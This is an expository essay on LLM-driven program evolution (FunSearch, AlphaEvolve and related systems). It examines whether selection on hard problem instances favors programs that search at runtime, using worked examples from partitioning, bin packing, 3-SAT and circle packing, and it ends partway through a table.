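# Why selection on hard problem instances favors programs that search at runtime

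## Programs that construct an answer and programs that search for one

Program evolution is a method for designing algorithms automatically. A language model rewrites programs, fixed code runs each rewrite and scores its output, and the next rewrites start from the programs that score well. Two systems from Google DeepMind made the method widely known. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) introduced FunSearch, and *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) presented its successor.

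The selected programs often run a search themselves, trying many candidate answers each time they run and returning the best one. One explanation is that selection on hard problem instances favors programs that search, because a search adapts to each instance and can use extra computing time to find better answers, while a fixed rule does the same thing every time. Testing this explanation requires knowing which programs count as searching, which is not obvious.

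### The program-evolution loop

In each turn of AlphaEvolve's loop, the system draws on a database of earlier programs for a parent program and a few others to serve as inspiration. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and any background the user has written. The language model, or proposer, replies with an edit to the parent. The system applies the edit, and the evaluator runs and scores the resulting child program. The system then adds the child and its score to the database.

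The evaluator is ordinary code, usually written by the user, and the language model does not change it. It runs each program on one or more instances, which are concrete cases of a problem, such as one list of items to pack into boxes. Selection acts on the program's fitness, usually its average or best score over the instances. FunSearch typically uses the mean. It discards programs that exceed their time or memory limits or return invalid output, and it draws on high-scoring programs more often when it builds new prompts. Among programs with identical scores on every input, it prefers shorter ones.

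Romera-Paredes and colleagues evolved a single function, drawing on the order of a million samples from a fast, fairly small model for each result. AlphaEvolve, by Novikov and colleagues, needs only thousands of samples from stronger models and can edit whole files of up to hundreds of lines. A few hundred lines can hold an entire search algorithm, which often would not fit in ten or twenty.

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) gives a definition that covers most current versions of these agents: a task with an executable evaluator, an archive of candidate programs, one or more language models that modify them, and a procedure that picks which programs feed the next round. In AlphaEvolve-style systems, people design the selection procedure in advance. *AgentDiscover* (2026) describes a newer arrangement in which an autonomous agent runs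 it. A verifier still scores the results, so whether a program survives still depends on a measured score.

### Two levels of search

The loop searches over programs. A program inside the loop may also search over answers to the instance it is given. Writers on the subject call both processes "search", sometimes on the same page.

In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) give the example of finding a graph on 50 vertices with as many edges as possible but no triangles and no cycles of length four. A standard approach is local search, which starts with a complete answer, here a random graph, and makes small changes to it. It adds or removes an edge, keeps the change if the score improves, and repeats until no change helps. FunSearch applies the same idea to a Python program that generates a graph, with a language model making the changes.

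Researchers drew this distinction well before language models could write usable code. They studied "hyper-heuristics", methods that look for good problem-solving rules. In *A Classification of Hyper-heuristics Approaches*, Burke, Hyde and colleagues define these methods as working on a space of heuristics rather than directly on a space of solutions. They also separate disposable heuristics, made for one problem and then discarded, from reusable ones, made for unseen instances of the same class.

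A large outer search can produce a program with no inner search. FunSearch's best-known result is an example. A cap set is a collection of vectors with entries 0, 1 and 2, no three of which sum to zero modulo 3. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a cap set with 512 members, larger than any known before. Only four of its 140 separate experiments reached that size. The resulting program builds the same 512 vectors every time it runs and tries no alternatives, because all the searching happened during evolution.

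AlphaEvolve lets the user choose what to evolve. Novikov and colleagues list four options for the same problem: the raw answer, a function that constructs the answer from scratch, a search algorithm that runs within a fixed computing budget, or search algorithms together with the intermediate answers they are meant to improve. Georgiev and colleagues evolved search programs by default when they wanted a good mathematical object and did not care how readable the code was. In those runs, the winning programs search partly because the researchers set up the task that way.

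### Counting candidates

A workable way to tell the two kinds of program apart is to count the candidate answers each generates before returning one. A constructive rule builds a single answer step by step, never revises a step, and returns the result. A program that searches at runtime generates many candidate answers to the given instance and compares them while it runs.

Number partitioning shows the difference in an example small enough to check by hand. The task is to divide a list of numbers into two groups whose sums are as close as possible. *The Easiest Hard Problem* (Mertens, 2003) uses the list 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, which sums to 30, so a perfect division has 15 in each group.

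The greedy rule takes the numbers from largest to smallest and puts each into the group that is lighter so far. The 8 goes into group A and the 7 into group B. The 6 goes into B, which is lighter by one, and brings it to 13. The 5 goes into A, which also reaches 13. The groups are now balanced, but the 4 is still left. Placing it in A gives {8, 5, 4} and {7, 6}, which sum to 17 and 13, so the answer is off by 4 even though every step looked sensible.

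A program can take this answer and check what happens if one number from A trades places with one number from B. There are six such swaps:

| Swap (A for B) | Sum of A | Sum of B | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 for 7 | 16 | 14 | 2 |
| 8 for 6 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| 5 for 7 | 19 | 11 | 8 |
| 5 for 6 | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| 4 for 7 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 for 6 | 19 | 11 | 8 |

Swapping the 8 and the 6 gives {6, 5, 4} and {8, 7}, which both sum to 15. The program has reduced the difference from 4 to 0 by comparing at most seven candidates, the greedy answer and its six variations.

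The result depends on which small changes the program allows. If it can only move single numbers from one group to the other, without swapping, it gets stuck at a difference of 4. Moving the 4 changes the sums from 17 and 13 to 13 and 17, and every other move increases the difference. This program is still doing local search, like the first one.

On the list 4, 3, 3, 2, the greedy rule puts the 4 in A, both 3s in B and the 2 in A, so both totals are 6. No search can improve on that, so testing swaps only adds running time. Whether a search beats a rule therefore depends on the instance, even when the search starts from the rule's answer.

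### A continuum

A program's count of candidates can fall anywhere from one to all of them, with no natural dividing line. Mertens describes a second constructive rule, the differencing method, which repeatedly replaces the two largest numbers with their difference. Each replacement commits the two numbers to opposite groups but leaves open which group each one joins. On 8, 7, 6, 5, 4 the method ends with {8, 6} against {7, 5, 4}, a difference of 2. A program could run both constructive rules and keep the better answer, which would give it a count of two. The swapping program has a count of up to seven. Five numbers can be split in sixteen ways, exactly one of them perfect, and a program that lists every split has a count of sixteen.

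*Stochastic Tree Search* (Ruml, 2001) treats both greedy rules and full searches as ways of searching a tree. Each decision is a fork, and the complete answers are at the tips of the branches. A greedy rule visits a single tip and never backtracks, while other methods visit more. Random probing goes down the tree many times, choosing at random at each fork. GRASP makes probes that favor the greedy choice, then applies local search to each resulting answer.

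A greedy rule can also be extended into a search. At each step the rule puts a number in the lighter group, and the only alternative is the heavier one. A program that explores both options at every step will eventually cover all possible divisions. *From Approximate to Optimal Solutions* (Korf, 1995) does this with the differencing method. The program first returns the answer that plain differencing would give, then keeps finding better ones for as long as it has time. It behaves like a constructive rule if stopped after the first answer, and becomes an exhaustive search that skips branches which cannot help if allowed to finish.

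So the count can depend on the instance as well as on the code. Mertens ran this program on random 20-bit integers and found that for lists of more than about 80 numbers, its first answer was perfect, so it stopped there. The same code backtracked heavily on lists of around 20 numbers.

A constructive rule may compare many possible next steps, as when it looks at every open box before placing an item, but this is not a search, because the rule builds only one answer. The count of candidates should include abandoned partial answers, because a solver that abandons a million of them and then returns the first answer it completes is searching. Beam search, which extends several partial answers at once and drops the weakest, is harder to classify, because it is a modest search with a narrow beam of several partial answers and a greedy rule when the beam holds only one.

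The rule for building each candidate answer still matters when a program tries many of them. Ruml sampled random divisions of 128 very large numbers into two groups under several schemes. One scheme always added to the lighter group but chose at random between the two largest numbers left. It found much better answers than the standard scheme, which always took the largest number and chose its group at random. Both schemes were searches, but they differed in how much of the greedy rule they kept.

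### Online problems

In number partitioning, the whole list is available from the start. In an online problem, data arrive piece by piece, and the program must make each decision immediately and cannot revise it later. The standard example in this literature is online bin packing. Items of various sizes arrive one at a time, and the program tries to pack them into as few bins of a fixed capacity as possible. In the offline version, the program sees every item before it packs any.

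Sim, Renau and Hart (2025) describe the common hand-designed rules in *Beyond the Hype*. First Fit puts each item into the earliest-opened bin that has room for it. Best Fit puts it into the fullest bin that still has room. Both open a new bin only when the item fits in no open bin.

If bins hold 10 and items arrive in the order 5, 6, 4, 5, the first two items need separate bins, leaving gaps of 5 and 4. Best Fit puts the 4 into the gap of 4 and the last 5 into the gap of 5, so it needs only two bins. First Fit puts the 4 into the first bin, leaving gaps of 1 and 4, so the last 5 needs a third bin. First Fit does better if the items are 5, 6, 3, 4, 2. Best Fit puts the 3 into the gap of 4 and the 4 into the gap of 5, leaving a gap of 1 in each bin, so the final 2 needs a third bin. First Fit packs all five items into two bins.

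When the 3 arrives, the right bin for it depends on items still to come, so comparing every packing of the three items that have arrived would not show which bin to choose. The program also cannot swap items afterwards, as the partitioning program did. It could still simulate possible futures and choose the placement that does best on average, which would be a kind of runtime search, but the scores would be only as good as its guesses about future items.

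### Whether evolution wrote the search

Evolved code usually runs inside a template of fixed code. The template may contain a search, so a program can search at runtime even if the search didn't evolve.

FunSearch mostly used greedy templates. For cap sets, the fixed code starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the highest-priority vector that does not break the rule about triples. Only the priority function evolves, and it began as a constant. For online bin packing, the fixed code puts each item in the bin with the highest score, and the scoring function evolved from Best Fit into rules that beat it on the benchmarks Romera-Paredes and colleagues used. Sim and colleagues print one such function, a list of if-then statements that score a bin by the space the item would leave: up to 3 units scores 3, up to 5 scores 2, up to 7 scores 1, and so on. Neither the templates nor the evolved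 functions search at runtime, since the template builds one answer and the function ranks next steps. These cases are not evidence that selection passes over searches, because the templates left hardly any room for one to evolve.

FunSearch did much worse without its template in a trial on admissible sets, which are collections of vectors that mathematicians use to build large cap sets. The supplement to *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* describes a variant in which the language model had to write code that output the entire list of vectors in order. The version with the template found a full-size set in two of five runs, and the variant found none. A supplied greedy step still turned the variant's ordered list into a set, so the trial provides little evidence about what proposers do when they control the whole algorithm.

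The scoring function can also be placed inside a fixed local search. The template starts from a complete answer and repeatedly changes it, and the evolved function selects which change to try next. WalkSAT, an older local search for logical formulas, works similarly. As Ruml notes, it relies on a function that picks out variables that might be worth changing. In the partitioning example, an evolved function might rank pairs of numbers by how close their difference comes to half the imbalance, and the search would first try swapping 8 for 6. The whole program searches, but the template supplies the search and only the function that guides it evolves. Every program in the population has the same search, so selection cannot have favored programs that search.

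How well an evolved scoring function performs also depends partly on the template around it. In a pilot for *A2DEPT*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) evolved scoring functions for the traveling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. They used a step-by-step constructive template and one that added backtracking, and found that functions evolved under one could fail under the other.

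A program can also call a search that somebody else wrote. A SAT solver looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, and good ones are the product of decades of engineering. Georgiev and colleagues mention SAT solvers among the tools that an AlphaEvolve program might use. In that case a library supplies the search, and the proposer made the decision to use it. The program contributes the encoding, which translates the problem into a formula and can matter a great deal. The FunSearch researchers gave the solver CP-SAT the task of finding admissible sets of five sizes, with 1,024 parallel runs of at least 50 hours for each size. It found only the smallest with the plain encoding, but found three of the five when given extra constraints that earlier mathematicians had worked out by hand.

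Pelleriti and colleagues give this kind of change its own label. They sorted the edits in 121 evolution runs into nine types, and "external dependency" and "architectural change" were among the types most likely to raise a program's score. The result for "external dependency" is less certain, because it was the only label on which their automatic annotation failed its check against human annotators.

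In the least restricted setup, the proposer writes the complete solver, which is what Chen and colleagues set out to do. Their system keeps imports and some basic functions fixed but lets the language model rewrite the main routine, including the order in which everything happens. If such a program backtracks or improves its answers by local search, the search came from the evolution loop, either in the model's first draft or in a later edit. When Chen and colleagues let the model write a backtracking policy as well as a scoring function, and then still more of the solver, the answers improved, but more of the programs failed to run.

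A program's search can come partly from people and partly from evolution. To find faster ways to multiply matrices, AlphaEvolve started from a minimal skeleton and designed many parts of a gradient-based optimizer, a search that repeatedly adjusts numbers in the direction that reduces an error. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the announcement published alongside the white paper, mentions changes to the optimizer, the starting weights and the error measure, made over 15 successive mutations. Counting the candidates that the finished program compares would not show which parts of the search people supplied and which parts evolution wrote.

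## Hard instances and what a fitness score rewards

The explanation that hard instances lead to searching programs has four premises:

1. Hard instances leave a gap between the best possible answers and the answers of any cheap fixed rule.
2. Runtime search narrows the gap within the computing time that the evaluator allows.
3. A search that works on the instances used for selection also works on other instances.
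4. Program evolution can reach programs that search.

If all four conditions hold, searching programs outscore fixed rules on hard instances, and selection favors them. Any one condition can fail on its own. A better fixed rule may score as well as a search, or a search may need more time than it gets. A search may work well only on the few instances it evolved on. The template may not allow a search, as in FunSearch's bin-packing runs.

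"Hard" has several meanings, and most of them do not support the first premise. The premise can look true by definition because people tend to call an instance hard when simple methods do badly on it.

### Four meanings of "hard"

An instance may be hard for one particular rule. For example, the greedy partitioning rule misses the perfect split of the list 8, 7, 6, 5, 4. *ACEvo* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines hardness this way, as the relative gap between a given solver's answer and the best known one. If the shortest round trip through some cities is 100 km and the solver's trip is 110 km, the gap is 10%. A large gap describes only that solver's performance, and another rule that needs no more computation may do better. On the same five numbers, the differencing method comes closer to an even split without any search.

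Instances that defeat every known method are of little use for selection, because searching programs and rules both fail on them. The gap is also hard to measure when nobody knows the best answer. Researchers then compare against a proven bound or a strong solver's output, and a loose bound may account for part of the gap they report.

Worst-case hardness is a property of a whole problem, not of a single instance. In *Understanding the Empirical Hardness of NP-Complete Problems*, Leyton-Brown, Hoos and colleagues (2014) point out that all known algorithms for NP-complete problems take exponential time in the worst case, yet solve many practical instances very quickly. Worst-case hardness is therefore weak evidence about the instances in any given evaluator. It is no evidence about a short fixed list of instances, because a program could store the answers and look them up, reaching a gap of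 zero with little compute and no search.

Finally, an instance may be hard only because it differs from the ones the program evolved on. A packing rule that evolved on items from one size distribution can do badly on another, while a rule of the same kind that evolved on the new items does well. In that case, the remedy is different training data.

The first premise requires instances on which every fast rule leaves room for improvement but more computation still helps. Nobody can test every fast rule, so the evidence that such instances exist is mostly that people have tried to find a good fast rule and failed. The longest record of such failures is for random 3-SAT.

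### Random 3-SAT

A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each containing three true-or-false variables, some of them negated. At least one of the three terms in each clause must be true. In a random formula, the variables in each clause are chosen at random, and each has an even chance of being negated. When Mitchell, Selman and Levesque published *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems* in 1992, AI researchers disagreed about what worst-case hardness meant in practice. The paper examines which collections of formulas are hard.

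Difficulty depends heavily on the ratio of clauses to variables. As the ratio rises past about 4.26, the share of random formulas that have a solution drops abruptly from almost all to almost none. Leyton-Brown and colleagues ran one of the best solvers for random formulas on instances with 400 variables, changing only the number of clauses. The average runtime peaked where about half of the formulas had a solution, and fell beyond that point even though the formulas were longer.

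Even at the peak, runtimes for formulas with the same number of variables and clauses differed by a factor of more than 100. Making an evaluator's instances larger also does not reliably make them harder. Formulas from hardware and software verification typically have hundreds of thousands of variables, yet solvers often finish them in seconds. The same solvers can get stuck on handcrafted formulas with only hundreds. Size does matter when the ratio is fixed. At the peak, formulas with 100 variables took milliseconds and formulas with 600 took about a day.

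Random 3-SAT also gives a rough measure of how well rules that take little compute can perform. One of the simplest looks for a variable that appears only negated or only unnegated, sets it to satisfy all of its clauses, deletes those clauses and repeats. Mathematicians have proved that this rule almost always succeeds on large formulas up to a ratio of 1.63. A rule that starts with the variables appearing in the most clauses raised the proven figure to 3.42, and Hajiaghayi raised it again in *The Satisfiability Threshold of Random 3-SAT Is at Least 3.52*. The best upper bound was then 4.596, meaning that almost no large formula beyond that ratio has a solution. *An upper bound of 4.268 for the random 3-SAT satisfiability threshold* (2026) lowers the bound to within 0.001 of physicists' estimate.

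In *Algorithmic thresholds in combinatorial optimization depend on the time scaling*, Angelini, Avila-González and colleagues (2025) measured how far local search gets. They mainly tested simulated annealing, which flips one variable at a time and sometimes accepts a flip that makes the solution worse, though less often as the run goes on.

| Method | Clauses per variable | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
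| Setting variables that appear in only one form | 1.63 | Proof |
| Setting the most frequent variables first | 3.42 | Proof |
| Best proven lower bound in Hajiaghayi | 3.52 | Proof |
| Simulated annealing, time growing as the square of size | 4.03 to 4.05 | Experiment |
| Simulated annealing, time growing as the cube of size | 4.11 | Experiment |
| Best local search, time growing in proportion to size | about 4.2 | Experiment |
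| Estimated limit beyond which solutions vanish | 4.267 | Physics calculation |

At ratios between 3.52 and about 4.2, local search finds solutions in a reasonable time, and these proofs do not show that any greedy rule can. The first premise requires a region like this. The table exaggerates the contrast because its upper rows list proven results and its middle rows list measurements. A greedy rule may well succeed somewhat beyond 3.52. The range also depends on the time allowed, since annealing can solve a formula with a ratio of 4.08 on one schedule but not on another.

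Failed attempts can make a problem look harder than it is. In XOR-SAT, a close relative of 3-SAT, each clause requires an odd or an even number of its variables to be true. Angelini and colleagues note that XOR-SAT has a property that, in many random problems, provably defeats a large class of algorithms, including annealing with a fixed number of passes over the variables. Yet Gaussian elimination, the textbook method for solving linear equations, solves XOR-SAT easily and without search. Someone who had tried only local search and greedy rules would have wrongly called those instances hard for every known method.

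### How scores turn hardness into selection

Suppose a fixed rule and a searching program both give perfect answers on easy instances. On hard instances the rule has a gap of 10% and the searching program a gap of 4%. Their mean gaps depend on the mix:

| Instances used for scoring | Rule | Searching program | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 easy | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| 95 easy, 5 hard | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.3 points |
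| 100 hard | 10% | 4% | 6 points |

The difference is 6 points times the share of hard instances. A difference of 0.3 points would be enough if nothing else affected the scores, because selection depends only on ranking. But other effects can hide a difference that small.

One such effect comes from sampling instances at random. Suppose each program gets its own 100 random instances, and each instance has a 5% chance of being hard. The rule will then score better in about one comparison in twelve, just because it got fewer hard instances. Scoring both programs on the same instances removes this error.

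A real difference on easy instances can change which program wins on the mixed set. If the searching program's answers on easy instances were 0.4% worse than the rule's, its mean gap on the mixed set would be 0.58%, and the rule would win with 0.5%. A set of hard instances would still favor the searching program by 6 points. Hard instances therefore enlarge the searching program's advantage and remove the cases where its disadvantages would count.

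Making the instances even harder can remove the advantage of programs that search at runtime. Suppose an evaluator gives one point for every formula a program solves. A program that leaves 2 clauses unsatisfied and a program that leaves 200 unsatisfied both get zero, so selection cannot favor either. Near the threshold, about half of the random formulas have no solution, and every program gets zero on those.

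Partial credit can distinguish between programs that fail to solve an instance. Angelini and colleagues track the number of unsatisfied clauses, which falls to zero when the search finds a solution. A random assignment leaves about one clause in eight unsatisfied, or roughly 530 in a formula with 1,000 variables and 4,260 clauses, so many scores are possible between a random assignment and a solution. Partial credit also helps in searches for Ramsey graphs, where a single forbidden pattern disqualifies a graph.

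Partial credit also changes which program wins. A program that always leaves 2 clauses unsatisfied never solves a formula, yet it has a better average than one that solves nine formulas in ten and leaves 30 clauses unsatisfied in the tenth.

### Average, worst-case and best-ever scores

An "average gap" can be calculated in different ways. Suppose a program's answer costs 110 on an instance where the optimum is 100, and it finds the optimum of 1,000 on another. Averaging the two gaps, 10% and 0%, gives 5%. Duan and colleagues' formula divides the average cost by the average optimum, which gives a gap of 0.9%. The second method gives little weight to small hard instances. This matters less in their main results, which they report separately for each instance size.

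Worst-case scoring uses only a program's poorest result. In the example with 95 easy and 5 hard instances, it restores the full difference of 6 points because the easy instances no longer dilute it. But if the searching program has gaps of 2% on four hard instances and 12% on the fifth, a rule with a constant gap of 10% beats it, even though the searching program's average on those five is still 4%. Searches that make random choices are especially vulnerable, because one unlucky run can determine the score.

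Best-ever scoring counts only the best answer a program finds. Georgiev and colleagues scored their evolved search programs this way, giving each program a fixed time budget, such as 100 seconds. A new program could start from the best answer any earlier program had found, and was judged on whether it could improve on it.

A score that counts only the best object found rewards programs with variable results. Suppose one program always finds an object worth 95, while another has a 90% chance of finding an object worth 80 and a 10% chance of finding one worth 99. The second program averages only 81.9, but in ten tries it has a 65% chance of reaching 99 at least once. A runtime search can make all ten tries in one evaluation. Georgiev and colleagues describe programs that examine millions of candidates after a single call to the language model, whereas a constructive rule produces one candidate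 and leaves the rest of its time unused. A long time limit and best-ever scoring may therefore favor search even when the instance is not especially hard.

The programs that win this way can be very specialized. Georgiev and colleagues expected broad searches to do well early in a run and problem-specific refinements later, when the best object was already good. The final result was often a chain of such programs. A late program in the chain has only improved one nearly finished object, which is no evidence that it could solve a new instance from the start.

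They also tried scoring programs across a range of problem sizes, hoping that AlphaEvolve would find a pattern in its answers for small sizes and turn it into a construction for every size. They found this more challenging, but it gave some of their most exciting results. The problems could be just as difficult as before, but under this score the ideal program was a general formula.

### Evolving the instances as well

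One way to test whether hard instances favor search is to keep making the instances harder and see how the programs change. In *Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery*, Ke, Li and colleagues (2026) evolved a population of solvers against a population of generators, which are programs that produce instances. Their system is called Algorithm Space Response Oracles, or ASRO. A solver's score is its average gap on the instances a generator produces. Solvers are evolved to make this gap small, and generators to make it large.

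In each round, the system tests every solver against every generator and records the gaps in a table. It then weights the solvers to minimize the largest gap any generator can cause, and weights the generators to maximize the smallest gap any solver can achieve. A language model evolves a new solver against the weighted generators and a new generator against the weighted solvers. The system adds both to the pools and repeats this for eight rounds. Old programs stay in the pools, so a new solver still has to handle earlier kinds of instance. At least 30% or 40% of the training instances, depending on the problem, come from an ordinary generator.

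The comparison program came from EoH, or Evolution of Heuristics, which uses the same kind of program search but a fixed source of instances. These are some of the average gaps on benchmarks:

| Problem and benchmark | Fixed source of instances | Co-evolved instances |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bin packing, same distribution as the fixed source | 1.56% | 1.20% |
| Bin packing, Hard28, random order | 8.40% | 8.06% |
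| Bin packing, Hard28, smallest items first | 40.02% | 12.45% |
| Traveling salesman, up to 200 cities | 0.77% | 0.21% |
| Traveling salesman, more than 1,000 cities | 4.20% | 3.00% |
| Vehicle routing, the X family | 25.71% | 13.65% |

The most informative row is Hard28 with the smallest items first. First Fit, Best Fit and the rule that evolved on fixed instances all had a gap of 40.02%. The co-evolved rule removed more than two thirds of that gap, so a rule that takes little compute can do better than those three. It is still a fixed scoring rule in a greedy template, like FunSearch's.

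A small example shows how this is possible. Suppose bins hold 10 and the items arrive in the order 3, 3, 3, 7, 7, 7. Best Fit puts all three 3s in one bin, and each 7 then needs its own, so it uses four bins. A rule that puts each 3 in a separate bin needs only three, because every 7 fits beside a 3. Ke and colleagues describe a similar change in their solvers. One generator produced sequences that were easy to pack at first but later left scattered, unusable gaps. The solver that evolved in response gave up some immediate fit to keep more useful space open.

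The remaining gap of 12.45% is not good evidence for search either, because Ke and colleagues measured it against the best packing possible with all items known in advance, or against a lower bound on that packing. A program that cannot see later items may be unable to reach that standard however long it computes. Evolving a rule also does not guarantee an improvement on older ones. *Behavior and Representation in Open-Weight Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization* (2025) cites Sim and colleagues' finding that several simple classical heuristics outperformed FunSearch's evolved ones across extensive benchmarks.

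Much of the improvement on the traveling salesman problem came from using varied city layouts. In a separate comparison, Ke and colleagues gave the EoH baseline a fixed mixture of five kinds of layout, with no generator working against it. On benchmark instances with 501 to 1,000 cities, this reduced its gap from 3.40% to 2.03%, while full co-evolution reached 1.73%. The mixture alone gave about four fifths of the improvement on these instances but only about two fifths above 1,000 cities, so the contest between solvers and generators also contributed. Some of the gain came from extra computing. When both methods had 2,200 seconds, their gaps on the largest instances were close, at 4.20% and 3.99%, although co-evolution kept a clear lead on smaller ones.

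The evaluations inside the loop were small. Each solver faced two instances per generator in bin packing, three in the traveling salesman problem and five in vehicle routing. All solvers faced the same instances, so none could win by drawing easier ones, but a bin-packing rule could still win because it happened to suit two lists of items. The benchmark results are better evidence than these scores, and Ke and colleagues report consistent improvement across five independent runs on the hardest benchmark for each problem.

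None of this produced more search. The templates for bin packing and vehicle routing were greedy, and only the function that ranks the next step could evolve. The traveling salesman template used guided local search, which improves a tour until it gets stuck, then changes its working distances to move the search elsewhere. Only the rule for changing those distances evolved. Harder instances therefore led to better rules and better guidance for a search people had supplied. Like FunSearch's runs, the experiment could not have shown selection favoring search.

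Duan and colleagues ran a similar contest, in which the template also supplied the search. Their generators produced traveling salesman instances that raised the gaps of existing programs from 0.7–3.5% to 6.8–13.6%. On hard instances with 400 cities, the co-evolved solver had a gap of 5.5% and its closest competitor had 7.3%. With 1,000 cities, the gaps were 7.67% and 7.79%. The larger instances were still much harder than standard ones, but they hardly separated the two best programs. Both research groups reward a generator for making solvers do badly, whether or not its instances separate good solvers from bad ones.

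The functions did more computation as they evolved. Duan and colleagues started from a function that returned the distances between cities. Later versions simulated approximate tours and computed the shortest network connecting all the cities, and the final one turned its analyses on or off depending on the size of the instance and the time available. The template required only a table of penalties, so simulating tours inside the scoring function was a small step toward runtime search. Finding out whether the hard instances caused this would require comparing these functions with ones that evolved for equally long on ordinary instances.

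## Turning runtime compute into better answers

A searching program has an advantage on a hard instance only if it can improve its answer before its time runs out. Whether this second premise holds depends on how fast the answers improve and how much time the evaluator allows.

### Quality against runtime

Suppose a constructive rule for the traveling salesman problem takes a tenth of a second to return a tour 12% longer than the shortest one, and returns the same tour if given more time. If a local search starts from a random tour, its result might be 40% too long after a tenth of a second, 12% after two seconds, 4% after 30 seconds and 3% after 100 seconds. The rule gives the shorter tour if the runtime limit is one second, but the search does if the limit is ten. A graph of tour quality against time would show a single early point for the rule and a curve for the search that rises steeply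 and then flattens.

A search can also start from the rule's tour. If it always keeps the best tour it has found, it does at least as well as the rule whenever the budget lets the rule finish. Only a better rule can then beat it, unless the evaluator penalizes running time.

Anytime algorithms produce an answer early and improve it for as long as they run. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* describes them as a way to trade computing time for answer quality in tasks such as controlling a mobile robot, where finding the best possible answer is infeasible or not worthwhile.

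Johnson and McGeoch (1997), in *The Traveling Salesman Problem*, judged methods by both running time and tour length. The best constructive rules, which build a tour piece by piece, typically come within 10–15% of the shortest tour in relatively little time. 3-Opt, a local search that removes three links from a tour and reconnects the pieces, gets within 3–4%. The Lin–Kernighan method, which varies how many links it replaces, gets within 1–2%. DIMACS's *Results Page* puts the classic constructive rules at more than 15% above a lower bound on the shortest tour. Constructive rules do unusually well on this problem, and Johnson and McGeoch note that the same approach performs poorly on many other combinatorial problems.

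Evolved programs show the same pattern. *HeurEvo* (Wu, Barbalho and colleagues, 2026) gave programs from several systems up to 120 seconds per instance. Two of the systems, ReEvo and RefineEvo, evolve a function inside a template, and the paper tried each with three templates. The gaps below are averages over four test instances, measured against the best tour the commercial solver Gurobi found in 48 hours. A negative gap means a shorter tour than Gurobi's.

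| Template | ReEvo | RefineEvo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constructive rule | +15.37% | +23.22% |
| Ant colony (many randomized constructions, with feedback) | +9.96% | +12.72% |
| Guided local search | −0.79% | −0.79% |

The constructive rules left most of the two minutes unused. With guided local search, the two systems' gaps matched on both the training and test instances. Both systems probably found the same tours, which suggests that the template's search mattered more than the function that guided it.

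### Repeated tries

The simplest search makes independent tries and keeps the best one. If each try succeeds with probability p, then all n tries fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each independent try succeeds with probability p = 0.01, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63% in 100 tries and almost 100% in 1,000. If p = 10⁻¹², a million tries have only about a one-in-a-million chance of producing a success. An even chance of success takes about 0.69/p tries, which is 69 for p = 0.01 and roughly 700 billion for p = 10⁻¹². At 10,000 tries a second, 700 billion tries take more than two years.

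Faster code has the same effect as a longer time budget. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) reproduces the notes of an AI agent that made its packing program about five times faster by removing slow loops. If each try independently has a 1% chance of success, making 500 tries instead of 100 in the same time raises the chance of at least one success from 63% to 99.3%.

The formula assumes that every try has the same chance of success, but an average success rate can hide differences between instances. Suppose a search succeeds in 10% of its tries across many instances. If every instance has p = 0.1, 50 tries solve 99.5% of them. If p is 1 on a tenth of the instances and 0 on the others, 50 tries solve the same tenth that one try does. More runtime helps only on instances where the search has some chance of success.

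### Guidance

Guidance can make an impractical search easy. For example, 40 on-off switches have about 10¹² combinations, and suppose only one is correct. A random guess then succeeds with probability p of about 10⁻¹². If each check returns the number of correct switches, the program can flip them one at a time, keep the flips that raise the count, and finish after at most 41 checks. If each check returns only whether all 40 are correct, flipping one switch at a time is no better than guessing.

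The difference lies in the runtime objective, the quantity a program uses to compare candidates while it runs. When Georgiev and colleagues looked for arrangements of cylinders that all touch each other, they used a score based on the distances between cylinders. This score made the search faster and more successful because it changes with every movement, whereas most small movements leave the number of touching pairs unchanged.

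Most problems are less orderly than the switches, and a local search often stops at a local optimum, an answer that no small change improves. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* gives an example in its notes from circle packing, where the task is to place circles of any size in a unit square, without overlap, to maximize the sum of their radii. The paper gives the number of circles as 29, but the best sum of 2.84267 and the layout of six rows of five match the record for 30 circles in Packomania's *The best known packings of variable-sized circles in a square*, which lists only 2.79034 for 29.

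Many random starts led to a sum of 2.83688, and a few led to 2.83418. Starting from a hexagonal grid also reliably led to about 2.8369. The agent found the best packing, partly by luck, when it shifted the grid's circles slightly at random and repeated the search 100 times. Running the original search longer from the same grid would not have helped, because it had already stopped improving.

Restarting can help a stuck search, but it discards what the search has already found. In *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing*, Sander (2026) began with a solver that used many fresh starts. The language model's first successful change was to add basin hopping, which disturbs the best packing so far and then improves it again. Two of its next three attempts also succeeded, first adding a pool of good packings to build on and then hexagonal starting layouts. The sum of the radii over 12 problem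 sizes rose from 59.39 to 59.90. The time limit stayed at 120 seconds per size, so the gain probably came from using that time better, although this was a single run.

A program can also get its guidance from training. The puzzle game 2048 is an online problem in which the player slides numbered tiles on a small grid to merge equal ones. In *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2026), a coding agent wrote complete solvers that had one second of computing time per game. The agent's instructions included a short statement of values, which varied between groups of runs, and the best group averaged 132,455 points. Published players that use large trained networks to judge positions score more than 600,000. The networks don't explain the whole difference, since one of these players had a full second for every move. A smaller trained network scored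 only 99,916.

### Why returns diminish

The more independent tries a program makes, the less likely the next one is to beat the best so far. If no two tries give equal scores, the nth try beats all the earlier ones with probability 1/n. On average, 100 tries set a new best about five times, counting the first try, and a million tries do so only about 14 times.

Guided searches also slow down as good answers leave less to improve. These are four sums of radii for 26 circles, from Liang and colleagues and Packomania, in order of size:

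| Packing found by | Sum of radii | Gain over the row above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaEvolve | 2.635862756 | |
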